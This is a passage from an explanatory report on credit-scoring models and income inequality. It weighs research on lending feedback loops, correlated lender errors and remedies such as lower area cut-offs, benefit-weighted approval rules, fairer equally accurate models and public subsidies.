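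Liu and colleagues found this kind of harm when they applied the model to US credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the lender four times what it earned on a repaid loan, a rule requiring equal approval rates lowered the average score of Black borrowers. When a default cost ten times what the lender earned on a repaid loan, the lender was more cautious and the rule didn't lower the average. A rule requiring equal true positive rates didn't lower it in either case.

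The changes of 75 and 150 points are assumptions, and the first looks large. A 75-point gain from one repaid loan would close two-thirds of the gap in average scores that Bakker and colleagues found between people from the poorest and richest fifths of families. If repayment raised scores by less, borrowers would need a higher chance of repaying to break even, and an extra loan would help fewer people.

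Loan size may also affect whether the gap grows. *Closed-Loop View of the Regulation of AI* (Zhou, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical lender that offers up to $50,000 to everyone who has never defaulted. Lower-income borrowers may default more often on such a large loan, and the lender refuses them in later rounds. A limit tied to salary could let them repay a smaller loan and build a credit record. The paper's example limit of three times annual salary would be below $50,000 only for people earning less than about $16,700, so it is better read as an illustration than as a policy.

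### When accuracy improves because borrowers do worse

*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) extends the model to the lender's results when the same people apply again. Someone just below the break-even point who gets a loan and repays it is a safer borrower the next time. In one simulation using the 2003 scores, lowering the cut-off for Black applicants from about 655 to 580 reduced the lender's losses in the next round. This gives lenders some reason to approve more marginal applicants, although the comparison leaves out the extra losses in the first round.

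The result is more worrying if the lender cares only about accuracy. Suppose 100 applicants each have a 45% chance of repaying. A lender with a 50% cut-off refuses them all, this year and next, and is wrong in 45 cases each year. A lender with a 45% cut-off approves them all, and 55 default. If a default lowers a person's chance of repaying to 10% and repayment doesn't raise it, next year this lender refuses the 55 who defaulted and approves the 45 who repaid. It is wrong in roughly 30 cases. Its accuracy in the second year is 70%, compared with 55% for the stricter lender, because the defaults made 55 people less likely to repay, so refusing them is more often correct.

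Valdrighi and colleagues found the same effect in a deliberately extreme simulation in which scores could fall after a default but never rise. As the lender approved more Black applicants, its accuracy in the next round improved while their average chance of repaying fell. When they measured the lender's profits and losses on approved loans instead of accuracy, the harmful policy no longer looked better. A lender that checks a model's accuracy on returning customers could therefore mistake harm to borrowers for an improvement in the model. But the simulation doesn't show how often this happens, and it compares racial groups after only one round of lending.

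### Why one group's scores barely rose

*Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* simulates several rounds of lending to invented applicants in two racial groups, A and B. Approved applicants' credit scores rise after each round. Group B's scores barely improve under either the ordinary model or a "fair" one. The paper describes this result as a possible "poverty trap".

The paper's other results suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the models approved few applicants. The gap and ratio it reports between the groups' approval rates imply that the ordinary model approved about 9% of group A and less than 1% of group B. The version that equalised approval rates by race still approved about 9% of each group. If only approved applicants' scores can rise, the average score will hardly improve in a group where more than nine out of ten people are refused.

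The lender also lost money under every model at the simulation's standard interest rate and default losses, so a real lender would not have continued on those terms. The paper doesn't give the number of rounds or the size of the score changes. It shows that equal approval rates can leave an existing gap in scores open, but not that the gap grows or that low-income borrowers face a trap.

### Who is left for other lenders?

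A wrongly refused applicant can try another lender, but this helps only if the second lender doesn't make the same mistake. If three lenders each wrongly refuse 30% of good applicants, and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will refuse only 2.7% of good applicants. If they all make the same mistakes, that share rises to 30%. It is probably closer to 30% when lenders buy the same score or train similar models on the same credit files.

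Farboodi, Kondor and Kurlat (2025), in *Equilibrium Spillover of Big Data*, build a theory of a market in which mistakes coincide. Borrowers are either good, meaning they repay, or bad, meaning they default. Each also has an opacity, ω, between 0 and 1, which measures how hard they are to judge. A lender with screening skill α recognises a good borrower if

ω < β + α(1 − β)

where β sets the balance between wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals. With β at 0.5, a lender with a skill of 0.2 recognises good borrowers whose opacity is below 0.6, while one with a skill of 0.8 recognises those below 0.9. If a skilled lender misjudges someone, every less skilled lender does too.

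Borrowers apply to the cheapest lender first and move on if it refuses them. The market then splits into three parts. Traditional lenders charge a low rate and serve people who are easy to judge. High-tech lenders charge higher rates and serve good borrowers who are harder to judge. Everyone else borrows at the highest rate from lenders that don't screen.

Good borrowers who use lenders that don't screen benefit when traditional lenders approve bad borrowers by mistake. Suppose 80 good borrowers and 20 bad ones reach the lenders that don't screen. If each borrows the same amount and bad borrowers repay nothing, these lenders break even at an interest rate of 25%, leaving aside their other costs. If traditional lenders improve and stop approving 10 bad borrowers by mistake, those 10 join the pool and the break-even rate rises to 37.5%, including for the 80 good borrowers, who are no riskier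 than before.

New technology can hurt or help the most opaque borrowers, those who are hardest to judge, depending on whom it helps lenders screen. Farboodi and colleagues find that the most opaque are worse off if shared bank data make it cheaper to screen a wide range of other borrowers, but can gain if the data cover only the borrowers who are easiest to judge. They also gain if AI makes it cheaper to screen opaque borrowers, because the new lenders take customers from lenders that don't screen, which then have to cut their rates to lend out their money.

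The theory covers the short run, when existing lenders can change their rates but not their technology. It also classifies people by opacity rather than income. Poorer applicants with thin files may be more opaque, but well-paid immigrants or self-employed people may be too. The economists marked the 2025 draft as preliminary and released another working paper, *Credit Markets with New Screening Technologies*, in October 2026, so details of the theory may have changed.

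Some evidence suggests that competition works differently in markets with high-risk borrowers. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Competition and Selection in Credit Markets* reports that more competition in these markets is associated with higher prices for car loans. This could be because each lender's refusals make its rivals' applicants riskier, but a correlation can't establish that.

### What data on real borrowers would have to show

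Chatterjee, Corbae and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Scores and Inequality across the Life Cycle*, report that credit scores rise and spread out as people age, while inequality in income and consumption also grows. A feedback loop could produce this pattern, but so could lenders learning which borrowers had been reliable all along, or people's finances drifting apart for reasons unrelated to credit.

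In Bakker and colleagues' data, the gap between young adults with low and high credit scores seems to have lasted rather than grown. It shrank slightly over 12 years, but a gap between groups chosen by their starting scores tends to shrink anyway, because some people's scores are only temporarily unusually low or high. The comparison is also between score groups rather than income groups.

Some links in the loop are better supported by evidence than the loop as a whole. For example, people with past defaults borrowed more after Chile deleted their records, so a default on file seems to reduce later borrowing. But we lack evidence that using a more accurate model over several rounds of lending makes the gap between rich and poor larger than it would otherwise have been.

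To test that, researchers would need to follow applicants, including those refused, for several years. They would need each person's starting income, every later application and decision, and repayment records from all lenders. A lender would also have to assign applicants at random to the old or new model. To measure the effect on rival lenders, the experiment would have to vary the model across whole local markets, not just among one lender's applicants.

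A cheaper first step would be to look up the later borrowing of people in existing trials. For example, researchers could use the Nigerian lender's records to check whether people below the usual cut-off who got a first loan were more likely to qualify for later ones, or whether defaults kept more of them from borrowing again.

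## What would narrow the gap, and what would it cost lenders?

Lenders could approve more of the creditworthy people in poorer areas at a small cost in profit. In a simulation with US credit records, a lower cut-off for those areas reduced the lender's profit by about 0.6%, but the lender also approved more people who later defaulted. Lenders could instead consider how much a loan would help each applicant, or search for an equally accurate model that refuses fewer poor people, though the evidence for both is thinner. Another option is to keep the current models and help poor households with public money.

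### A lower cut-off for poorer areas

In the simulation by Meursault and colleagues, a lender using XGBoost and a single cut-off approved 91% of creditworthy people outside low- and moderate-income (LMI) areas and 85% of those inside them. The researchers then lowered the cut-off for LMI areas until the lender approved about 91% of creditworthy people there too. They kept the cut-off for other areas unchanged, so nobody outside LMI areas lost approval. The Philadelphia Fed gives the example of lowering the minimum score in LMI areas from 700 to 650.

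A lender can apply separate cut-offs without a new model. They work with any score, including one bought from a company that keeps the formula secret. But a lower cut-off doesn't make the score better at telling good risks from bad, so the lender has to accept more of both.

How many more depends on how imprecise the scores are. In the earlier example with R = 0.5, the lender approved 16% of the poorer group, including 32% of its good applicants. To approve 91% of the good applicants, as it did in the richer group, the lender would have to approve 74% of the poorer group, and more than three-fifths of the people it approved would be below its standard.

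The gap in the US data is much smaller, and closing it costs the lender much less. For every 100 people in LMI areas, the lender originally approved 2.3 who later defaulted. Lowering the cut-off raised that number to 4.1, an increase of almost 80%, and raised the number of approved people who repaid from 58.6 to 68.2, according to the paper.

That last increase, of 9.6 good approvals per 100 people, looks too large, because closing a gap of about 6 percentage points can add at most about 6. It also seems inconsistent with the paper's measure of profit, which adds one unit for each repaid loan and subtracts four for each default. By that measure, 9.6 more repaid loans and 1.8 more defaults would raise profit, but the paper reports a loss. About 5 more good approvals per 100 people would fit both the gap and the loss. In that case, roughly one in four of the newly approved borrowers would default.

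Meursault and colleagues count those defaulters as losers from the policy. If 5 of every 100 residents gain and 1.8 lose, the lower cut-off helps borrowers overall only when the harm from a default is less than about 2.8 times the benefit of a repaid loan. If each borrower who repays gains $500 and each who defaults loses $1,000, the net gain is $700 per 100 residents. If the gain from repaying is only $100 and the loss from defaulting is unchanged, the result is a net loss of $1,300.

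These harms may matter more where defaults are common. Burlando, Kuhn and colleagues, in *Helping Borrowers Recover from Loan Default*, point to high default rates in digital lending in low- and middle-income countries. A lender worried about these harms could lower the cut-off only part of the way. Meursault and colleagues also tested cut-offs one-third and two-thirds of the way down, which narrowed the gap less but cost less profit.

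### Can a better model pay for it?

Meursault and colleagues argue that lenders can cover the cost of separate cut-offs by switching to a better model at the same time. They set the profit from XGBoost with a single cut-off at 1,000. On that scale, logistic regression, the older type of model, earned just under 990, and XGBoost with separate cut-offs earned just under 995. A lender that made both changes would close a gap of 7 percentage points and still earn about 0.5% more than before.

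However, the same lender could adopt XGBoost, keep a single cut-off and earn about 1% more. The gain from the better model would cover the cost of the lower cut-off, but it gives the lender no reason to choose it. A lender that already uses machine learning has this gain already, so lowering the cut-off would only reduce its profit.

The estimated cost also depends on the assumption that four repaid loans cover the loss from one default. Meursault and colleagues say that a lender with a typical portfolio of prime credit cards may need six, while one with subprime cards may need about three. Their profit measure counts every loan equally, whatever its size, and uses repayment of existing debts as a proxy for repayment of a new one. The 0.6% figure is therefore a rough estimate for one generic loan product, and no lender has yet tested it with real customers.

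Neighbourhoods are also an imprecise way to reach poor people, and Meursault and colleagues suggest that lenders could explore cut-offs by household income too. It isn't clear that US fair-lending law allows separate cut-offs by area, because where someone lives can stand in for race. In the 2025 journal version, Meursault and colleagues propose trying area cut-offs in "special purpose credit programs", which US law permits for people who would otherwise struggle to get credit.

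### Scores that count the borrower's benefit

With a lower cut-off, the lender treats everyone in an LMI area alike, however much or little they would gain from a loan. *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data* proposes a rule that adds each applicant's expected gain to the calculation:

approve if (1 − α) × expected profit + α × expected benefit ≥ 0

The lender or a regulator chooses α, the weight given to the borrower's benefit, from 0 (only profit counts) to 1 (only the borrower's benefit counts). At 0.1, the lender accepts a loss of up to $1 for every $9 of benefit to the borrower. The table applies the rule to three invented applicants.

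| Applicant | Expected profit | Expected benefit | α = 0 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −$20 | $300 | Refuse | Approve | Approve |
| B | $50 | −$100 | Approve | Approve | Refuse |
| C | −$60 | $300 | Refuse | Refuse | Approve |

If the lender knows the profit and benefit exactly, no other rule produces more benefit for the same profit. Each unit of benefit also costs the least profit at first, because the lender starts with people like A, who would gain a lot and cost it little.

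A lower cut-off for one area is a crude version of this rule. If a lender accepts an expected loss of up to $20 on any loan in an LMI area, it makes the same decisions as if every loan there had the same extra benefit. The paper proves that limiting the difference in approval rates between two groups similarly amounts to assuming that loans have a positive benefit for everyone in the disadvantaged group and a negative one for everyone in the other.

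### What the Nigerian figures show

*Credit Scores That Prioritize Customer Welfare* applies the rule to the Nigerian trial of small phone loans. It estimates that the lender could raise average wellbeing by 11% for 0.1% less profit, or by 61% for 1% less. Further gains cost much more. Raising α from 0.1 to 0.5 roughly quadrupled wellbeing but cut profit by 27%.

The percentage gains look large partly because they start from a low base. Under the most profitable policy, the estimated average effect of a loan on wellbeing was negative. If that effect were −0.05 standard deviations, an 11% gain would bring it to about −0.045 and a 61% gain to about −0.02, so the average customer would still be slightly worse off.

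The trial's design may have produced that low starting point. The trial couldn't measure the effect of a loan on applicants above the usual cut-off, and their estimated gain was close to zero. A profit-maximising lender lends mainly to these applicants. An improvement of 0.03 standard deviations is 60% on a base of 0.05, but only 10% if they really gain 0.3 from a loan. A lender that trusted the estimates might also refuse some high-scoring applicants because they appear to gain nothing, when nobody knows what they gain.

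The paper estimates profit and benefit from the applicant's credit score alone, so two people with the same score always get the same decision. Because the rule does not use income, it would favour poorer applicants only if low scores went with low income.

The profit figures leave out the fixed cost of making a loan. The average first loan was about $15, so a cost of $1 per loan would equal about 7% of the money lent. Many of the small profit sacrifices could then become large, because the rule works by adding customers who are already unprofitable.

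The benefit is also uncertain because it covers only three months and Björkegren and colleagues found no significant effect on income or spending. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Providing Digital Loans to Assess their Impact on the Welfare of Users* describes the welfare-sensitive scores as still in development.

Poor estimates of benefit can do harm. *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data* tests this on shellfish records, where the benefit was environmental. When a model learned to predict the benefit from only 16 examples, giving its predictions any weight reduced the total benefit. With 33 examples, the rule worked reasonably well. Benefit to borrowers is presumably harder to predict, and lenders can learn about it only from trials, which cover far fewer people than repayment records do.

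The paper's simulations also suggest that lending to the poor could be a difficult case. A good profit score partly makes up for a noisy benefit score when profit and benefit tend to rise together, but noise does more harm when they move in opposite directions, as the Nigerian estimates suggest they do.

### Equally accurate models with smaller gaps

A lender may be able to narrow the gap without using a separate cut-off or measuring benefit, because equally accurate models can make different mistakes. Suppose 50 lower-income and 50 higher-income people apply for loans, all of whom would repay. One model wrongly refuses 8 lower-income applicants and 2 higher-income ones, while another refuses 5 of each. Both are 90% accurate, but the second refuses three fewer lower-income applicants.

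Such ties are common because the facts in a credit file overlap. Someone who is short of money may have high card balances, late payments and several recent applications for credit, so models that put different weights on these facts can predict default about equally well. Chance also contributes, because developers usually train a model on a random part of their data and many training methods include other random steps. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) suggests comparing different types of model as well as different versions of the same type.

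A lender can narrow the approval gap only so far this way. If 95% of higher-income applicants and 80% of lower-income applicants would repay, a perfect model approves exactly those people, which leaves a gap of 15 percentage points. Any smaller gap requires some mistakes. But real models are far from perfect, and Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, show that in most reasonable settings there is a model with the same accuracy and a smaller gap. Finding such a model is often feasible, although finding the one with the smallest gap can take an impractical amount of computing.

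Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, trained thousands of models on each of three public datasets, one of them about mortgages. Between the best and worst models, the gap in approval rates or similar outcomes often varied by about 20%, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. Most of the benefit came early, and after about 60 models each new one reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percent on average. The computing cost about $0.00004 per model.

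The gains would probably be smaller at a real lender. Hays and colleagues trained their models on samples of 3,000 records, while lenders often have hundreds of thousands or millions. Models trained on more data tend to agree more, which leaves less choice between them. Public mortgage data usually lack credit scores and repayment records, so they can't show whether the chosen model is just as good at predicting default. The study compared legally protected groups, not income groups.

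*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) comes closer to a test by income. It uses 7,414 personal loan applications at Commonwealth Bank in Australia to compare applicants from the most disadvantaged quarter of regions with all other applicants. It found models with smaller gaps in predicted risk between the two groups and about the same AUC as the standard models.

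The evidence for equal accuracy is weak, though, because the researchers simulated the repayment outcomes in the test, using a model they had fitted to a fifth of the applications. The bank funded about 45% of applications, and only 2% of those loans defaulted within five months, so that model was probably fitted to only about 13 defaults. The regions are also about the size of US counties, so many people in the disadvantaged ones may not be poor. The study did find that testing models only on approved borrowers understated the gaps, so lenders that have no other data may underestimate their own.

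Developers can also narrow a gap by changing how the model is trained. In the audit of a Southern European lender, *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* reports that giving some past applicants more weight raised the approval ratio to 0.85 and lowered AUC by 0.011. This result is hard to rely on because the audit's figures contradict each other. The cost also depends on how fairness is defined. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) reports that in earlier tests on credit data, profits and levels of access varied widely with the definition used.

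### Why lenders don't always choose the fairer model

For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 people who work on fair lending in the US, including engineers, lawyers and regulators. Most of those who described a search for fairer models said their firm removed one input at a time and retrained the model. A few described training thousands of models and picking the fairest of those that performed within 1% or 2% of the best.

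Other firms accepted almost no loss of performance. One participant had worked with modellers who treated a change of 0.000001 in AUC as meaningful. Some participants found this inconsistent, because lenders let a model's performance fall by far more before retraining it. Executives usually had the final say and could reject a fairer model if they thought it cost too much.

Participants said lenders did this work mainly because regulators inspected it, and the main tests covered race and sex. Lenders could use the same methods to compare income groups, but have less reason to now that US regulators have stopped enforcing disparate-impact rules under the main fair-lending law.

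The search also has its own fairness problem, because if equally accurate models disagree about an applicant, that person's chance of a loan depends partly on which model the lender happens to pick. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* cites the argument that this becomes serious mainly when many lenders use the same model. Choosing the model with the smallest gap doesn't remove the element of chance, but it gives the lender a reason for its choice.

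### Who pays?

Who bears the cost depends on the remedy. The table includes the income-balanced policy that Athey and colleagues simulated, in which a lender picks the most profitable applicants within each income group.

| Remedy | Estimated cost | Who pays at first |
|---|---|---|
| Lower cut-off in LMI areas | 0.6% of simulated profit | The lender, and borrowers who default |
| Rule that weighs benefit | 0.1% to 1% of profit in Nigeria, before fixed costs | The lender, and profitable applicants it now refuses |
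| Equally accurate model | Very little computing, and sometimes a small loss of accuracy | Applicants approved only by the other model |
| Income-balanced lending | About half of the profit gained from better prediction | The lender |
| Subsidy for each loan | $40.80 in the three-band example | Taxpayers |

Lenders may pass their costs on to other borrowers. In the three-band example, lending to the low-income band at the usual rate would lose $4,080. To recover that from the other 200 borrowers, the lender would have to charge each about $20 more on a $1,000 loan. Middle-income borrowers would pay as much as high-income ones. A rival that refused the low-income band could offer everyone else a cheaper loan and take the first lender's customers. A lender facing strong competition is therefore unlikely to subsidise the low-income band for long unless regulators require its rivals to do the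 same.

Regulators have sometimes expected lenders to give up some revenue. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) describes cases against Honda's and Toyota's finance companies in which the CFPB proposed fairer pricing policies that would all have reduced the lenders' interest income.

### The case for helping poor households directly

Separating prediction from policy could also mean leaving inequality to governments, which can deal with it through taxes and spending. A government can tax richer people more than middle-income borrowers and aim help at poor households rather than poor areas. Lenders can then keep using their most accurate estimates, so fewer people get loans they can't repay.

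A government could pay lenders to make loans that would otherwise lose money. In the three-band example, a subsidy of $40.80 would be enough to get a loan for a low-income borrower, who gains $400 from it on average, or $100 with the benefits reversed. The same amount in cash would be worth only $40.80 to them. But if defaults are so harmful that the average borrower loses $32, the cash is better. If half of the subsidised borrowers would have got a loan anyway, the cost to taxpayers of each extra loan doubles to $81.60.

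Some economists would give a dollar of benefit more weight when it goes to a poorer person. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) argues for doing this when governments assess new rules. If the weight is inversely proportional to income, a dollar for someone earning $20,000 counts as much as $5 for someone earning $100,000. These weights strengthen the case for helping poorer people, but they don't show whether a loan or cash would help more.

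Cash transfers don't have to be repaid, and they can reach people whom a change of model would miss, such as applicants far below the cut-off and people who don't apply for loans. Most low-income adults in the Federal Reserve survey carried no card balance, so cheaper card borrowing would do little for them.

But a transfer doesn't correct a lender's mistake. Someone who could repay a $150,000 mortgage but whose credit file is too thin to prove it would still be refused, and no realistic transfer would buy the house. Better data could help some of these people, although in the US tests, using bank records lowered approvals for lower-income applicants as a group.
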